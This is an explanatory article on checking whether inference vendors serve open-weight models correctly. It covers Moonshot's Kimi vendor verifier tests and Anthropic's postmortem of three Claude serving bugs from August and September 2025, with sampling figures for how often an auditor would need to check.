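Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can sell access to them. It released *K2 Vendor Verifier* because customers who choose a vendor by price and speed may overlook differences in accuracy. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* page documents a version of the test, which sends a fixed set of conversations to a vendor and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. The test doesn't replay the model's calculations. In each conversation, the model can call tools, such as a search function. The test measures how often the vendor's model calls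 a tool in the same cases as Moonshot's, and whether the calls have the correct format.

Moonshot ran the test on its Kimi K2 Thinking model in November 2025 at temperature 1. Its own service made 1,958 tool calls, all in the correct format. For its Turbo service, Moonshot gives a similarity of at least 73% in the decisions to call a tool. Random sampling alone can therefore cause considerable disagreement between two services from the same company. It may also account for some of the disagreement behind the 61–72% that Karvonen and colleagues quote for some vendors, although their figures come from an earlier round of tests.

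The comparison needs a tolerance too, and a wide one, so it is better at detecting broken software than slight quantization. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer used it to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM until the model's tool calls came closer to those of Moonshot's service.

With its later model K2.6, Moonshot released a broader set of tests called Kimi Vendor Verifier. Clauday's *Moonshot ships KVV*, a short news post, lists six parts, including tool calls, image questions, long mathematical answers and programming tasks. According to the post, Moonshot had traced widespread odd benchmark results for K2 Thinking to faults in the software that served it. Because the tests are public, a vendor could still recognize the prompts and use a better configuration for them.

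### Three bugs that Anthropic's tests missed

A company can also check its own service for faults like the three that Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports. These affected Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025. Karvonen and colleagues describe the last two as one bug, but Anthropic traced them to different causes.

| Fault | Began | Anthropic's fix or rollback |
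|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long prompts | 5 August | 4 September |
| Unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters, received high probabilities | 25 August | 2 September |
| The selection of candidate tokens sometimes dropped the most likely one | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. The benchmarks were noisy, and Claude often recovered from an isolated wrong token and still gave a final answer that looked good. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. A replay with a tolerance examines each token, so a later recovery wouldn't hide an earlier error. It could also run automatically, without an engineer reading the text.

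The routing fault shows why the size and spread of a sample matter. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but 16% in the worst hour. If a check caught 95% of the affected answers, an auditor would have needed about 390 checks at first, and 19 in that hour, for a 95% chance of finding one. It is unclear whether a replay would have caught them that reliably, because Anthropic doesn't say how the calculations on the other servers differed. Routing was "sticky", meaning that later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so an auditor who sent many requests in one conversation could have missed the fault.

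The top token first went missing because of a rounding problem. Anthropic's models calculated probabilities in bf16, but the compiler for Google's TPU chips moved some steps to fp32. Different parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the top token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround for temperature 0 in December 2024. Its engineers removed it in August 2025, when they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens.

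The approximate method failed only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same code gave correct results on CPUs. A verifier that copies the provider's chips, compiler and batch sizes to reduce noise could therefore reproduce the fault and accept the answer. An independent implementation would need a wider tolerance, but it would catch the fault whenever the missing token scored well above the others, because rounding could not produce such a large gap.
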